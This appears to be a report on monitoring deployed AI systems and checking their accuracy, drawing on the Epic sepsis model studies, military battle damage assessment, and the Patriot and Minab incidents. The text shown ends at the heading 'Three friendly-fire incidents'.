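*Input monitoring* compares incoming data with the data from development or testing. For the detector, engineers could track brightness, camera height and the share of images with snow. *Sustaining model performance for covid-19 detection from dynamic audio data* (2024) describes a more general method, applied to a program that detects COVID-19 from sound recordings. The researchers calculated a statistical distance between the development data and later recordings, then looked for points where it rose significantly.

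Input monitoring can miss a change in what the inputs mean, such as when an enemy starts moving troops in civilian pickup trucks. It can also raise alarms about harmless changes. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) notes that not all shifts in data cause a significant loss of performance, so retraining after each one could waste money.

*Output monitoring* tracks the system's outputs, such as the number of alerts per day or the average confidence score. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists excessive alerts and frequent overrides by staff among the practical warning signs. But errors can cancel out in the alert count. If, for every 10,000 vehicles, the detector missed 200 more military ones and wrongly flagged 200 more civilian ones, it would still raise 2,000 alerts, but its precision would fall to 80%. The number of alerts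 can also change because the traffic has changed, even when nothing is wrong with the software.

*Outcome monitoring* compares the system's answers with the truth, as the weekly review of 50 alerts does. It is the only one of these methods that measures errors directly, but it is also the slowest and most expensive, and it depends on someone finding out the truth.

### When the true answer arrives late or never

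A hospital must wait 30 days to fully score a program that predicts whether patients will survive that long. If the program starts failing today, the hospital could rely on it for another month before the outcomes reveal the problem. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also checking how well the program's scores predict five-day survival. A decline in those predictions would give an earlier warning, although the program could keep predicting early deaths well while getting worse at later ones. Armies face similar delays when they learn the truth about a vehicle only after ground troops reach it, and their assessments after strikes also contain errors.

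An operator may never learn whether the system was right about cases it didn't flag. Analysts check the alerts that appear on the screen, so a truck that the system misses goes unrecorded. The same problem arises when AI reports chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist reading them. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. It warns against relying on reports of harm, because people rarely report incidents involving medical devices.

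This kind of sampling requires checking many more vehicles when the condition is rare. In the town behind the front, where only 2% of vehicles are military, about one unflagged vehicle in 480 is a missed military one. Nine out of ten random samples of 50 unflagged vehicles would contain no missed military vehicles. The team could sample more heavily from vehicles that scored just below the alert threshold, where misses are more likely, but it would then have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sample.

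People can also change the outcome by acting on a prediction. Suppose a hospital program warns that a patient is likely to develop an infection, and doctors prevent it with antibiotics. The record then shows a warning followed by no infection, so a useful warning can be counted as a false alarm. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call such treatments "confounding medical interventions".

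*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) concludes that a chart of the raw results can raise alarms too often or too rarely. One remedy is to weight each case according to how likely staff were to treat such a patient. To estimate those likelihoods, the hospital has to run the program for a while and observe how staff respond before formal monitoring starts. In simulations described in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), a method designed for a 10% false-alarm rate reached that rate only as the amount of data unaffected by such treatment grew.

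### Why weekly checks raise false alarms, and how a CUSUM chart helps

If each weekly check has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm and precision stays at 90% all year, the probability of at least one false alarm in 52 checks is 1 − 0.975⁵², or about 73%. After two or three fruitless investigations, the team may start to ignore the alarm. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) reports experiments in which a scheme that repeated an ordinary statistical test without correcting for the repetition far exceeded its intended 5% false-alarm rate.

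The team could demand a worse result before it raises an alarm, but it would then be slower to notice a modest decline. A *CUSUM chart*, short for cumulative sum, handles this better because it adds up small excesses from week to week. In the form given in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), the running total for an upward shift is

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − μ₀ − k)

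For the detector, xᵢ is the number of wrong alerts among the 50 reviewed in week i, and μ₀ is the expected number, 5. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up in the total, S. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, h. Common choices are half a standard deviation for k and four standard deviations for h. The standard deviation here is about 2.1 alerts, so the team rounds k to 1 and sets h at 8.5. Each week, the team adds the number of wrong alerts above 6 to S, or subtracts the shortfall if there are fewer than 6, but never lets S go below zero.

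| Week | Wrong alerts out of 50 | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | +2 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | +3 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | +2 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | +2 | 10: alarm |

No single week had the ten wrong alerts needed to trigger the simpler rule, but the seven weeks together produced 51 wrong alerts out of 350, compared with the 35 the team expected.

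A lower h would detect a decline sooner but cause more false alarms. The next table compares this chart with rules that use only one week's data at a time. It gives the average wait for a false alarm while precision is still 90%, and the average wait for a true alarm after precision falls to 85%.

| Rule | Wait for a false alarm | Wait for a true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more wrong in one week | 41 weeks | 5 weeks |
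| 11 or more wrong in one week | 107 weeks | 8 weeks |
| CUSUM with k = 1 and h = 8.5 | About 200 weeks | 6 to 7 weeks |

The CUSUM chart detects the decline sooner than the stricter weekly rule and gives fewer false alarms. The looser weekly rule detects it a little sooner still, but gives a false alarm in most years. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), CUSUM gives the best possible trade-off between the time to a false alarm and the worst-case delay. That result assumes that engineers know what the data look like before and after the change, which they seldom do. For a sudden collapse, such as the move to the town, a weekly rule would work just as well, and a team can run both methods.

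### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals have already faced this problem on a large scale with a model that estimates the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Early treatment saves lives. The software company Epic built the model into its patient-record system, where it repeatedly updates each patient's estimated risk and can alert staff. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it before anyone independent had tested it widely.

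In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospital stays in the University of Michigan's hospital system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The main measure was the *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

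Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that the model's AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases (its *sensitivity*). It missed 1,709 cases, even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of those alerts were correct.

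*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), a study of five Colorado hospitals with a co-author from Epic, gives the closest thing to a sensitivity figure from the developer. The model's sensitivity was 66%, twice the Michigan figure, and 44% of its alerts were correct, compared with 12% in Michigan. Much of the gap in precision arose because sepsis occurred in 18% of the Colorado stays but only 7% of the Michigan stays. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, the Colorado error rates would have made only about 20% of alerts correct. Michigan's lower sensitivity accounts for most of the remaining drop to 12%. The two studies also used slightly different thresholds and quite different definitions of sepsis, so these results don't show that the model had deteriorated between them.

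Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Identifying those patients matters, but at a higher threshold the model would have caught even fewer than 33% of cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold, so Epic's reply does not undermine the main finding.

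A better explanation is that Epic and the researchers measured different things. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, co-author Karandeep Singh explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after the intervention. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong on its own terms. However, it credited the model with recognising patients whom doctors were already treating. There were signs of this in the Colorado study, where the score typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

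University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study of 77,000 patients that measured the effect of timing. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted all its predictions. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The same software at the same hospital could therefore look excellent or almost useless depending on which predictions are counted, so the monitoring plan should specify which ones to count.

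In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found similar weaknesses in the model at two emergency departments in Texas. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within the recommended six-hour window, and half of its alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different kind of model that hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and improved on the old version, which scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. But to catch 60% of cases, one health system needed an alert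 threshold of 14 and another needed 37. A hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could miss many patients or send its nurses far too many alerts.

| Study | Version | Encounters | AUC | Share of alerts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett and colleagues, 2019 | 1 | 8,206 | 0.73 | 44% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 12% |
| Ostermayer and colleagues, 2024 | 1 | 145,885 | Not given | 7.6% within six hours |
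| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 2 | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |

The alerts may have made the second version look better than it was. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers used those orders to identify sepsis. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by running a locally trained copy of version 2 with its scores hidden from clinicians. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. A hospital that switched definitions could easily mistake the resulting change in AUC for a change in the model.

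Measured performance also depends on whether results are counted per hospital stay or per prediction. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 on 31,951 hospital stays. Judging each stay by its highest relevant score gave an AUC of 0.86, and 14.5% of alerts were correct. Judging predictions hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, gave an AUC of 0.62, and about 4% of alerts were correct. Neither method is simply right, but a hospital that expects the first set of figures and collects the second will think performance has dropped when the model has not changed.

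### Does a shift in the inputs predict worse results?

Input monitoring would save much of this effort if a shift in the data reliably signalled a loss of accuracy. Recent studies give mixed support for this. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracked fraud detectors through four successive periods without updating them, and every model got steadily worse. The inputs had shifted, but the study found no significant change in how they related to fraud, so an input monitor could have given a useful warning. That finding doesn't rule out a change in the pattern of fraud, though, because a statistical test can miss a small one.

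In contrast, *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a model that learned to detect attacks from 2015 data and did much worse on data from later years. The researchers attributed this mainly to a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. Resetting the alarm threshold with 2017 data could prolong the model's useful life, but they considered retraining more reliable. They also cautioned that one of the later datasets contained too few attacks to indicate performance well. The army would face the same difficulty with rare military vehicles in the town.

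Larger differences between test and use can noticeably reduce a model's performance. *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025) tested code-analysis models on collections of programs that were not in their training data, and performance dropped significantly. But the researchers picked those collections to create a difference, while an operator sees a difference in the inputs and has to guess whether it affects performance.

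How often models decline is also uncertain. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a finding by Vela and colleagues that performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, but rightly warns against reading this as a failure rate for deployed tools. Dutta and colleagues checked their sepsis model every week for over five months and detected no decline. That is a short test in one hospital system, but it suggests that a model can stay stable.

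These studies do not establish how often input alarms are false, and an operator would need to know that before acting on an alarm alone. The sensible response to an alarm is to check outcomes sooner. If the share of snowy images doubles on Monday, the team can review 200 alerts that week instead of 50, along with some vehicles the detector did not flag. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises finding the precise cause of a decline before changing the model. If the detector is doing worse because troops are using pickup trucks, retraining it on snowy images would not fix the problem.

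## What can battle damage assessments and after-action reviews show about an AI system?

To check a detector's alerts, someone has to find out what each vehicle was. Two routines that armies already use to review operations could help. A *battle damage assessment* is the military estimate of the physical and functional effect of an attack on its target. An *after-action review* is a structured discussion of what people intended, what happened, why, and what to change. Armed forces developed both before they had AI systems to evaluate, and neither was designed to establish whether software had identified a target correctly.

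### What assessors look for after an attack

In the US armed forces, battle damage assessment is part of a wider process called *combat assessment*. The method comes from CJCSI 3162.02A, an instruction issued by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Targeting staff still learn it in the Joint Targeting School's five-day *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (syllabus, 2026).

Suppose an army bombs a truck-mounted radar that guides anti-aircraft missiles. Assessors start with the physical damage. They compare images from before and after the attack, watch the aircraft's video, read the crew's report, and conclude that the truck burned.

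They then assess the functional damage, or whether the radar can still do its job. Its appearance may not show this, since a radar with a scorched cab may still work and one that looks intact may have lost its power cable. Assessors therefore listen for its transmissions, and they estimate how long a repair would take. Finally, they consider the target system, which here is the enemy's whole air-defence network. Losing one radar may matter little if two others cover the same sky.

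Two more assessments run alongside these phases. In a *munitions effectiveness assessment*, weapons specialists check whether the bomb, its fuze and the delivery method worked as expected. In a *collateral damage assessment*, staff estimate the unintended harm to civilians and their property. Commanders use the results to decide whether to attack again.

| Assessment | Main question | Typical sources | Usual timing |
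|---|---|---|---|
| Physical damage | What did the attack break? | Aircraft video, crew reports, first images | Hours |
| Functional damage | Can the target still do its job? | Further images, intercepted signals, agents' reports | Hours to days |
| Target system | How well does the wider network work now? | All available intelligence | Days or longer |
| Munitions effectiveness | Did the weapon perform as expected? | Weapon data, video, impact points | Alongside the others, often later |
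| Collateral damage | What unintended harm did the attack cause? | Images, local reports, site visits | Hours to months |

Early assessments are often wrong. In *Assessing Airpower's Effects*, Rauch (2002) describes how planners in Europe during the Second World War waited up to a day for a first assessment and at least 48 hours for a final one. The Allies moved photo interpreters to the reconnaissance airfields, where they could usually send out a report within two hours of an aircraft's landing. But photographs taken during a raid were full of fire and smoke, which often made the damage look worse than it was. A leading British interpreter said that accurate photographs often took several weeks, because the enemy first had to pull down damaged buildings and clear the debris.

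A test team that uses damage assessments as evidence should therefore record the date of each one and replace early assessments when better information arrives.

### A precise hit on the wrong building

Suppose an AI system misidentifies a clinic as an enemy command post and recommends it as a target. An officer accepts the recommendation, and an aircraft bombs the building. The attack would still count as a success by three measures. Assessors record that the building was destroyed and correctly conclude that nobody can command troops from it any more, and weapons specialists find that the bomb landed within a metre of its aim point.

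Assessors might notice the mistake when they look at the target system, because the enemy still issues orders as before. But they could just as easily conclude that the enemy had a reserve headquarters. A collateral damage assessment is more likely to expose the error, provided someone finds out who was inside. The strike on the school in Minab makes such errors a practical concern.

Damage assessors check whether an attack had its intended effect. To validate the AI system, the army also has to know whether the system identified the target correctly. An attack can succeed against a target the system misidentified, or fail against one it identified correctly.

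| | The weapon has its intended effect | The weapon fails |
|---|---|---|
| The identification was correct | The attack succeeded and the software was right | The attack failed, but the software was right |
| The identification was wrong | The attack may count as a success, but the software was wrong | The attack failed and the software was wrong |

A missile that shoots down a friendly jet, as Patriot missiles did in 2003, belongs in the bottom left of the table because the missile worked as designed.

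If a weapon works in 95 out of 100 attacks regardless of the target, assessors who check only for damage will report about 95% success whether the software identified 99 of the 100 targets correctly or only 60. A high rate of successful strikes is therefore almost no evidence that an AI system chooses targets well.

### The records that link a strike to the software

To judge the software from a damage report, reviewers have to trace a single target from the original image to what troops or investigators later found on the ground. They need at least six records to do this.

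| Record | What reviewers cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| Software version | Whether the error began with an update |
| Inputs, such as video frames and maps | Whether the vehicle was clearly visible, or the map out of date |
| The system's recommendation | Whether the software or a person first proposed the target |
| The system's confidence score | Whether high scores go with correct answers |
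| The operator's change, if any, and its time | Whether a person corrected the error or introduced it |
| Later ground truth, with its source | Whether the identification was correct |

*Ground truth* here means the best later evidence of what the target was. All six records should carry the same target number, or nobody will be able to match them months later. The operator's change is easy to overlook. If the software suggested "truck" and an analyst changed it to "missile launcher", a wrongful strike counts against the analyst's judgement, and possibly the analyst's screen, but not against the detector.

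Armies have found even simpler record-keeping difficult. *Battle Damage Assessment* (Diehl and Sloan, 2005) describes a Pentagon programme that began in 2000 and spent three years testing how American forces assessed damage, mainly during exercises in Korea. The programme's staff found parts of each assessment scattered across unconnected systems. During one exercise, mission reports piled up for 24 hours because the simulation and the users' databases used different versions of a message format. Some assessors didn't use the system that showed last-minute changes to the target list, so they could waste effort on targets that were no longer valid.

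The programme's solution was a shared database in which staff could look up a target's number and name, whether a weapon had hit it, how bad the damage was and whether to attack again. These fields help a commander decide on another strike. Diehl and Sloan list no field for who or what proposed the target, so the database would need several more columns before an evaluator could use it to judge an AI system.

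### What an after-action review adds

After-action reviews can fill some of these gaps because the people who made the decisions take part. The US Army's 1993 guide to the method, TC 25-20, describes a professional discussion in which soldiers work out for themselves what happened and why. A leader guides it by asking what was meant to happen, what did happen, what went right or wrong and why, and how to do it next time. The aim is to learn from the event, and TC 25-20 warns against turning the discussion into a critique of individuals.

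Suppose the vehicle detector flags a bus as a missile launcher, and an analyst passes the alert on. An officer notices the mistake and cancels the attack. Damage assessors have nothing to assess, but the unit can still hold a review:

- The plan was for the analyst to compare every alert with a second image.
- According to the log, the analyst approved this one after six seconds without opening a second image.
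- Eleven more alerts were waiting, and the second image usually took 20 seconds to load.
- The unit decides to limit the queue, and an engineer speeds up the display.

An after-action review can also show the test team that analysts faced a long queue of alerts, which an image of a bomb crater cannot. If the analysts in the team's trials never had more than two alerts waiting, a long queue was outside the tested conditions.

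After-action reviews work less well for establishing what a target was. Everyone in the room may wrongly believe that a truck was military, and junior soldiers may hesitate to contradict an officer. People who know how an event ended also tend to remember the warning signs as clearer than they were. The review leader should therefore present the logs before asking for recollections, and list a target as unknown if nobody has confirmed its identity.

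Researchers at Oregon State University adapted the after-action review for people who assess AI. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (2022), Khanna and colleagues asked people who knew a type of strategy game to look for faults in a game-playing agent. Those who followed the structured review were, on average, almost six times as likely to find any particular fault as those who did not. This is encouraging evidence for using a fixed set of questions, although a war rarely leaves the complete record of events that a game does.

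A good review also doesn't guarantee change. After-action lessons helped the Pentagon programme find that units in Afghanistan and Iraq were sending mission reports in non-standard formats. The same wars exposed a shortage of trained damage assessors, which Diehl and Sloan call a lesson "not learned" from Desert Storm, Kosovo and even Afghanistan.

### Targets that nobody assesses

Assessors study attacks, so they don't look at targets that people rejected or that the software missed. This distorts any estimate of how well the software works.

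In the busy area near the front, the detector raises 2,000 alerts for every 10,000 vehicles, and 200 of them are wrong. Suppose analysts reject 150 of the wrong alerts and 100 of the correct ones. The army attacks the remaining 1,750 vehicles, of which 1,700 are military. If assessors judged every strike correctly, they would find that 97% of the vehicles attacked were military, although only 90% of the detector's alerts were correct. They would learn nothing about the 250 rejected alerts or the 200 military vehicles that the detector missed.

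The figure could also fall without any change in the detector. If tired analysts began approving every alert, the share of strikes with correct identifications would drop from 97% to 90%. An engineer who saw only the strike results might retrain the model, even though long shifts had caused the drop.

A decision not to attack can also be informative. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* recounts how Houston Cantwell, then an F-16 pilot in Afghanistan, and his wingman decided in 2010 not to bomb buildings from which gunmen were firing on a convoy. Cantwell said bombing would have been lawful, but the buildings were in a town and he feared for the people nearby. If software had recommended those buildings as targets, his refusal would have been valuable feedback on the recommendation, but a damage assessment would not have recorded it.

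Limited access to sensors also constrains damage assessment. Diehl and Sloan describe constant competition for aircraft and satellites between staff looking for new targets and staff checking targets already hit. By 2005 some commanders had begun to accept damage predictions from computer models of precision weapons without waiting for an assessment. A prediction can be good enough for deciding whether to bomb again. But it contains no new information about the target, so an evaluator who counted it as an outcome would only be repeating the army's assumptions.

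### What images leave out

Assessors who do examine a target usually rely on overhead images. Diehl and Sloan report that analysts in a 2002 exercise relied almost exclusively on images, though the simulation could generate reports from more than 50 other sources, including intercepted signals.

After the Second World War, American survey teams went to bombed sites and compared the damage with what photo interpreters had reported. Rauch writes that they found hidden damage at every type of target they surveyed. At synthetic oil plants, interpreters often missed broken water lines and electric cables, which were among the most serious problems for production. Some bombs went through a roof and exploded far below it, so photographs could show only the hole.

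Sensors have improved greatly since then, but an ordinary camera still can't see through a roof. People indoors may be invisible both before the attack and after it, when rubble covers them, so seeing no bodies is weak evidence that nobody died.

Assessors can also repeat the original mistake. If the file lists a building as a command post, they will look for signs of a damaged command post and may mistake a clinic's radio mast for evidence of one. They may also use the same map, drone footage and even informant as the people who chose the target, in which case their agreement adds little evidence that the target was correctly identified. To reduce this risk, one person can identify the building without seeing its label, as in the blind review of the detector's alerts, and another can assess the damage.

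### When reviewers miss half the errors

If a test team knows how often its reviewers make mistakes, it can adjust for them. Suppose reviewers at the front report that 90% of the detector's identifications were correct, the rate predicted from testing. Suppose also that they accept every correct identification but notice only half of the wrong ones.

Let *p* be the detector's true precision, *a* the share of correct identifications that the reviewers accept, and *c* the share of wrong ones that they catch. The share they report as correct, *r*, includes the wrong ones they failed to catch:

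r = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

Solving for *p* gives

p = (r + c − 1) / (a + c − 1) = (0.90 + 0.50 − 1) / (1 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.50 = 80%

If a detector raises 100 alerts and 20 are wrong, reviewers who accept the 80 correct alerts and ten of the wrong ones will report 90 correct identifications. The detector then seems to match its tests, which predicted ten wrong identifications in 100, but it has actually made 20.

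Epidemiologists use the same correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction's result depends heavily on how many errors the reviewers catch.

| Share of wrong identifications that reviewers catch | True precision if they report 90% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 90% |
| 80% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 25% | 60% |
| 10% | 0% |

The arithmetic in the last row is right, although the result looks absurd. If every identification were wrong and reviewers caught one in ten of the errors, they would still report 90% of the identifications as correct. If the reviewers' skill is unknown, their report is therefore consistent with almost any level of performance by the system.

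To measure the reviewers' skill, the team could mix in alerts whose correct answers it already knows, for example because a patrol inspected the vehicles. Suppose it plants 40 wrong identifications and the reviewers catch 20. Their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%, which puts the detector's precision somewhere between 71% and 85%. Uncertainty in the reported 90% would widen that range.

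The reviewers may also reject correct identifications. If they reject 5% of the correct ones and catch half of the wrong ones, a reported precision of 90% implies a true precision of 89%, almost as good as the tests predicted. The team therefore has to measure both kinds of mistake. The planted alerts must also be about as hard to judge as the real ones, since reviewers who easily spot a bus in bright sunlight may miss one under trees.

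### What ground surveys found in Kosovo and Iraq

Later evidence can differ greatly from a first estimate. In June 1999, as NATO's 78-day bombing of Yugoslav forces in Kosovo ended, American officials estimated the losses of heavy equipment. A team then searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter, and in September NATO published lower figures that combined the team's findings with other intelligence. In May 2000 *Newsweek* reported much lower numbers from an unpublished US Air Force report on the ground search.

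| | Estimate, June 1999 | NATO's revised count of successful strikes | Destroyed, according to the report in *Newsweek* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | About 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | About 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | About 450 | 389 | 20 |

The magazine also reported that investigators had found evidence for only 58 of 744 strikes that NATO had counted as confirmed.

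The lowest figures may be too low, because the team arrived after Yugoslav forces had left, and those forces could have taken damaged vehicles with them. A strike that damaged a tank without destroying it would also count in one column but not in another. But Yugoslav troops had put out decoys, and a pilot who hit a wooden tank could honestly report destroying a real one. An AI evaluator needs to find this kind of identification error, which looked like a success in the images from above.

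Counts of civilian deaths diverge even more. For *The Uncounted* (2017), an investigation in *The New York Times Magazine*, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of airstrikes in northern Iraq by the US-led coalition against the Islamic State and found that about one in five strikes in their sample had killed civilians. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157, so the rate in the sample was about 31 times the official one. The sample came from only three areas, which may not have been typical of the whole country, but they would have to be extremely atypical to explain so large a difference.

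Khan and Gopal also found that about half of the strikes that killed civilians had no discernible Islamic State target nearby. This matters more for AI than the death toll, because it suggests that many of the errors were in identifying the target rather than in hitting it. In 2021, after a later investigation of the Pentagon's records, Khan reported that the military had blamed misidentification in only 4% of its civilian casualty cases. At the sites *The New York Times* visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries.

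Part of the reason is that official investigators seldom go to the site. *In Search of Answers* (2020), by Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute and the Center for Civilians in Conflict, examined 228 US military investigations of civilian harm between 2002 and 2015 and found that investigators visited the site in 16% of them. A visit can be too dangerous while fighting continues, and journalists often arrive later, when it is safer. This is a reason to reopen an assessment after the front has moved.

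Staff at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress required the Pentagon to set up, might do this work. In 2025, a defence official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Trump administration wanted to close the centre but needed Congress to change the law first.

### Correcting casualty estimates with past strikes

Before an attack, planners estimate how many civilians it might harm. In principle, they can compare those estimates with what happened and adjust future estimates, a process called *recalibration*. Recalibration fails if the record of what happened is biased.

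Suppose planners expected an average of 0.1 civilian deaths per strike on a certain type of house, or 40 deaths over 400 strikes. The official record contains 20, so an analyst who trusted it would halve the estimate for future strikes. Field teams then investigate a random sample of 50 of the strikes and find 15 deaths, or 0.3 per strike. That implies about 120 deaths over the 400 strikes, so the analyst should have tripled the original estimate.

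Fifteen deaths in 50 strikes is also too little data for a reliable new estimate. If ten of the deaths occurred in one house, a sample that missed that house would give a rate of about 0.1 per strike, and planners would conclude that their original figure was fine. They need a larger sample, or at least a range around the estimate that shows how much it depends on a few bad strikes.

Recalibration must also separate errors in predicting blast damage from errors in choosing the target. If the blast damaged neighbouring houses more than expected, planners need a better model of the weapon. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict suggested to Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help by taking better account of local building materials and terrain. If the bomb hit the wrong house because the software picked the wrong target, a better blast model would make casualty estimates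 more accurate but would not correct the choice of target.

### Automated damage assessment

The number of targets will push armies to automate damage assessment. David Deptula, a retired general who ran air operations over Afghanistan, told the magazine that a war with China could involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day. At ten minutes per target, assessing 10,000 targets would take 1,667 hours, enough to fill eight-hour shifts for more than 200 people. In June 2025 a US Air Force squadron in Nevada tested an AI tool meant to speed up parts of the targeting cycle, which ends with assessment.

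Most automated methods compare images from before and after an event. Developers train them on collections such as *xBD* (2019), a public dataset of satellite images of natural disasters. Gupta and colleagues graded more than 850,000 buildings in these images on a four-level scale from no damage to destroyed. A model trained on these before-and-after pairs can search a whole city for collapsed roofs far faster than people could.

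Such a model estimates physical damage. It can miss the damage from a bomb that passed through the roof and exploded in the basement, as wartime interpreters did. A model trained on floods and earthquakes may also do worse on a city under bombardment, for the same reasons the New Zealand vehicle detectors did worse in Utah. And when it correctly grades a building as destroyed, its output doesn't show whether the building was a headquarters or a clinic.

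An army could use a second AI system to check the identification as well. Automation is most dangerous here, because two systems trained on the same data may make the same mistakes. For example, if 20 of 100 identifications are wrong, a second system that accepts the 80 correct ones and makes the same 20 mistakes would accept all 100.

| Automated grader | Wrong identifications caught | Precision it would report |
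|---|---|---|
| Uses separate evidence and catches 90% of errors | 18 | 82% |
| Uses the same images and catches half of the errors | 10 | 90% |
| A copy of the original detector, with the same images | 0 | 100% |

A system that makes all the same mistakes as the one it grades will give it the highest score. High agreement between two systems is therefore reassuring only if the evaluators know that the systems can fail in different ways.

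Shared data can cause the same problem even if the models are different. A program by the software company Palantir searches for schools, hospitals and other civilian buildings near a proposed target. It always consults the American military's list of protected sites, which can be out of date, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Suppose a barracks has become a school but isn't on the list. Software that checks the list before the attack will not flag the building, and a grader that checks the same list afterwards will confirm that the target was not a protected site.

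Palantir's developers suggest adding phone locations, recent videos and reports from aid workers. Those sources could be at least as useful after an attack, if evaluators reserve some of them for grading instead of using them to choose targets. A video of pupils leaving the building would be much stronger evidence than a second look at the list.

For now, an automated grader is better suited to ranking strikes for human review. It could put strikes with unexpected damage at the top of an assessor's queue, while staff also investigate a random sample of the strikes it does not flag. Without that sample, staff would miss errors that the grader and the original system share.

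## What did the Patriot and Minab investigations find?

In 2003 an American Patriot missile destroyed a British jet over Kuwait, and in 2026 two American Tomahawk missiles destroyed a school in Minab, Iran. The missiles hit what American forces had aimed at, so investigators had to determine why those forces had targeted a friendly aircraft and a school. The American and British governments published summaries of their Patriot reviews. The Pentagon has published nothing from its Minab investigation, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from anonymous officials.

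### What Patriot crews assumed

A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classes as threats. It identified targets by criteria that people had programmed, so the case concerns automation rather than machine learning. But its crews, much like the analysts with the vehicle detector, had to decide whether to act on a machine's label.

For the invasion of Iraq, the United States deployed up to 40 Patriot fire units and four allies deployed 22 more. The units were assigned to shoot down ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could also fire in self-defence at *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on a radar's signal. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, later found that the system had run largely automatically and that operators had been trained to trust its software. That approach suits a heavy missile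 attack, when operators have no time to study each track.

The Patriot system also depended on equipment outside the battery. Friendly aircraft were supposed to identify themselves through *identification friend or foe* (IFF), in which a radar unit sends an electronic challenge and the aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Planners also tended to assume that air defence systems routinely shared what they detected, so a Patriot crew would know about aircraft that a warship or surveillance plane had already identified.

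The military had good reason to doubt the first assumption before the war, because Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had performed poorly in many training exercises. The task force wrote that it remained "puzzled" that a lasting repair had never attracted enough support.

### Three friendly-fire incidents

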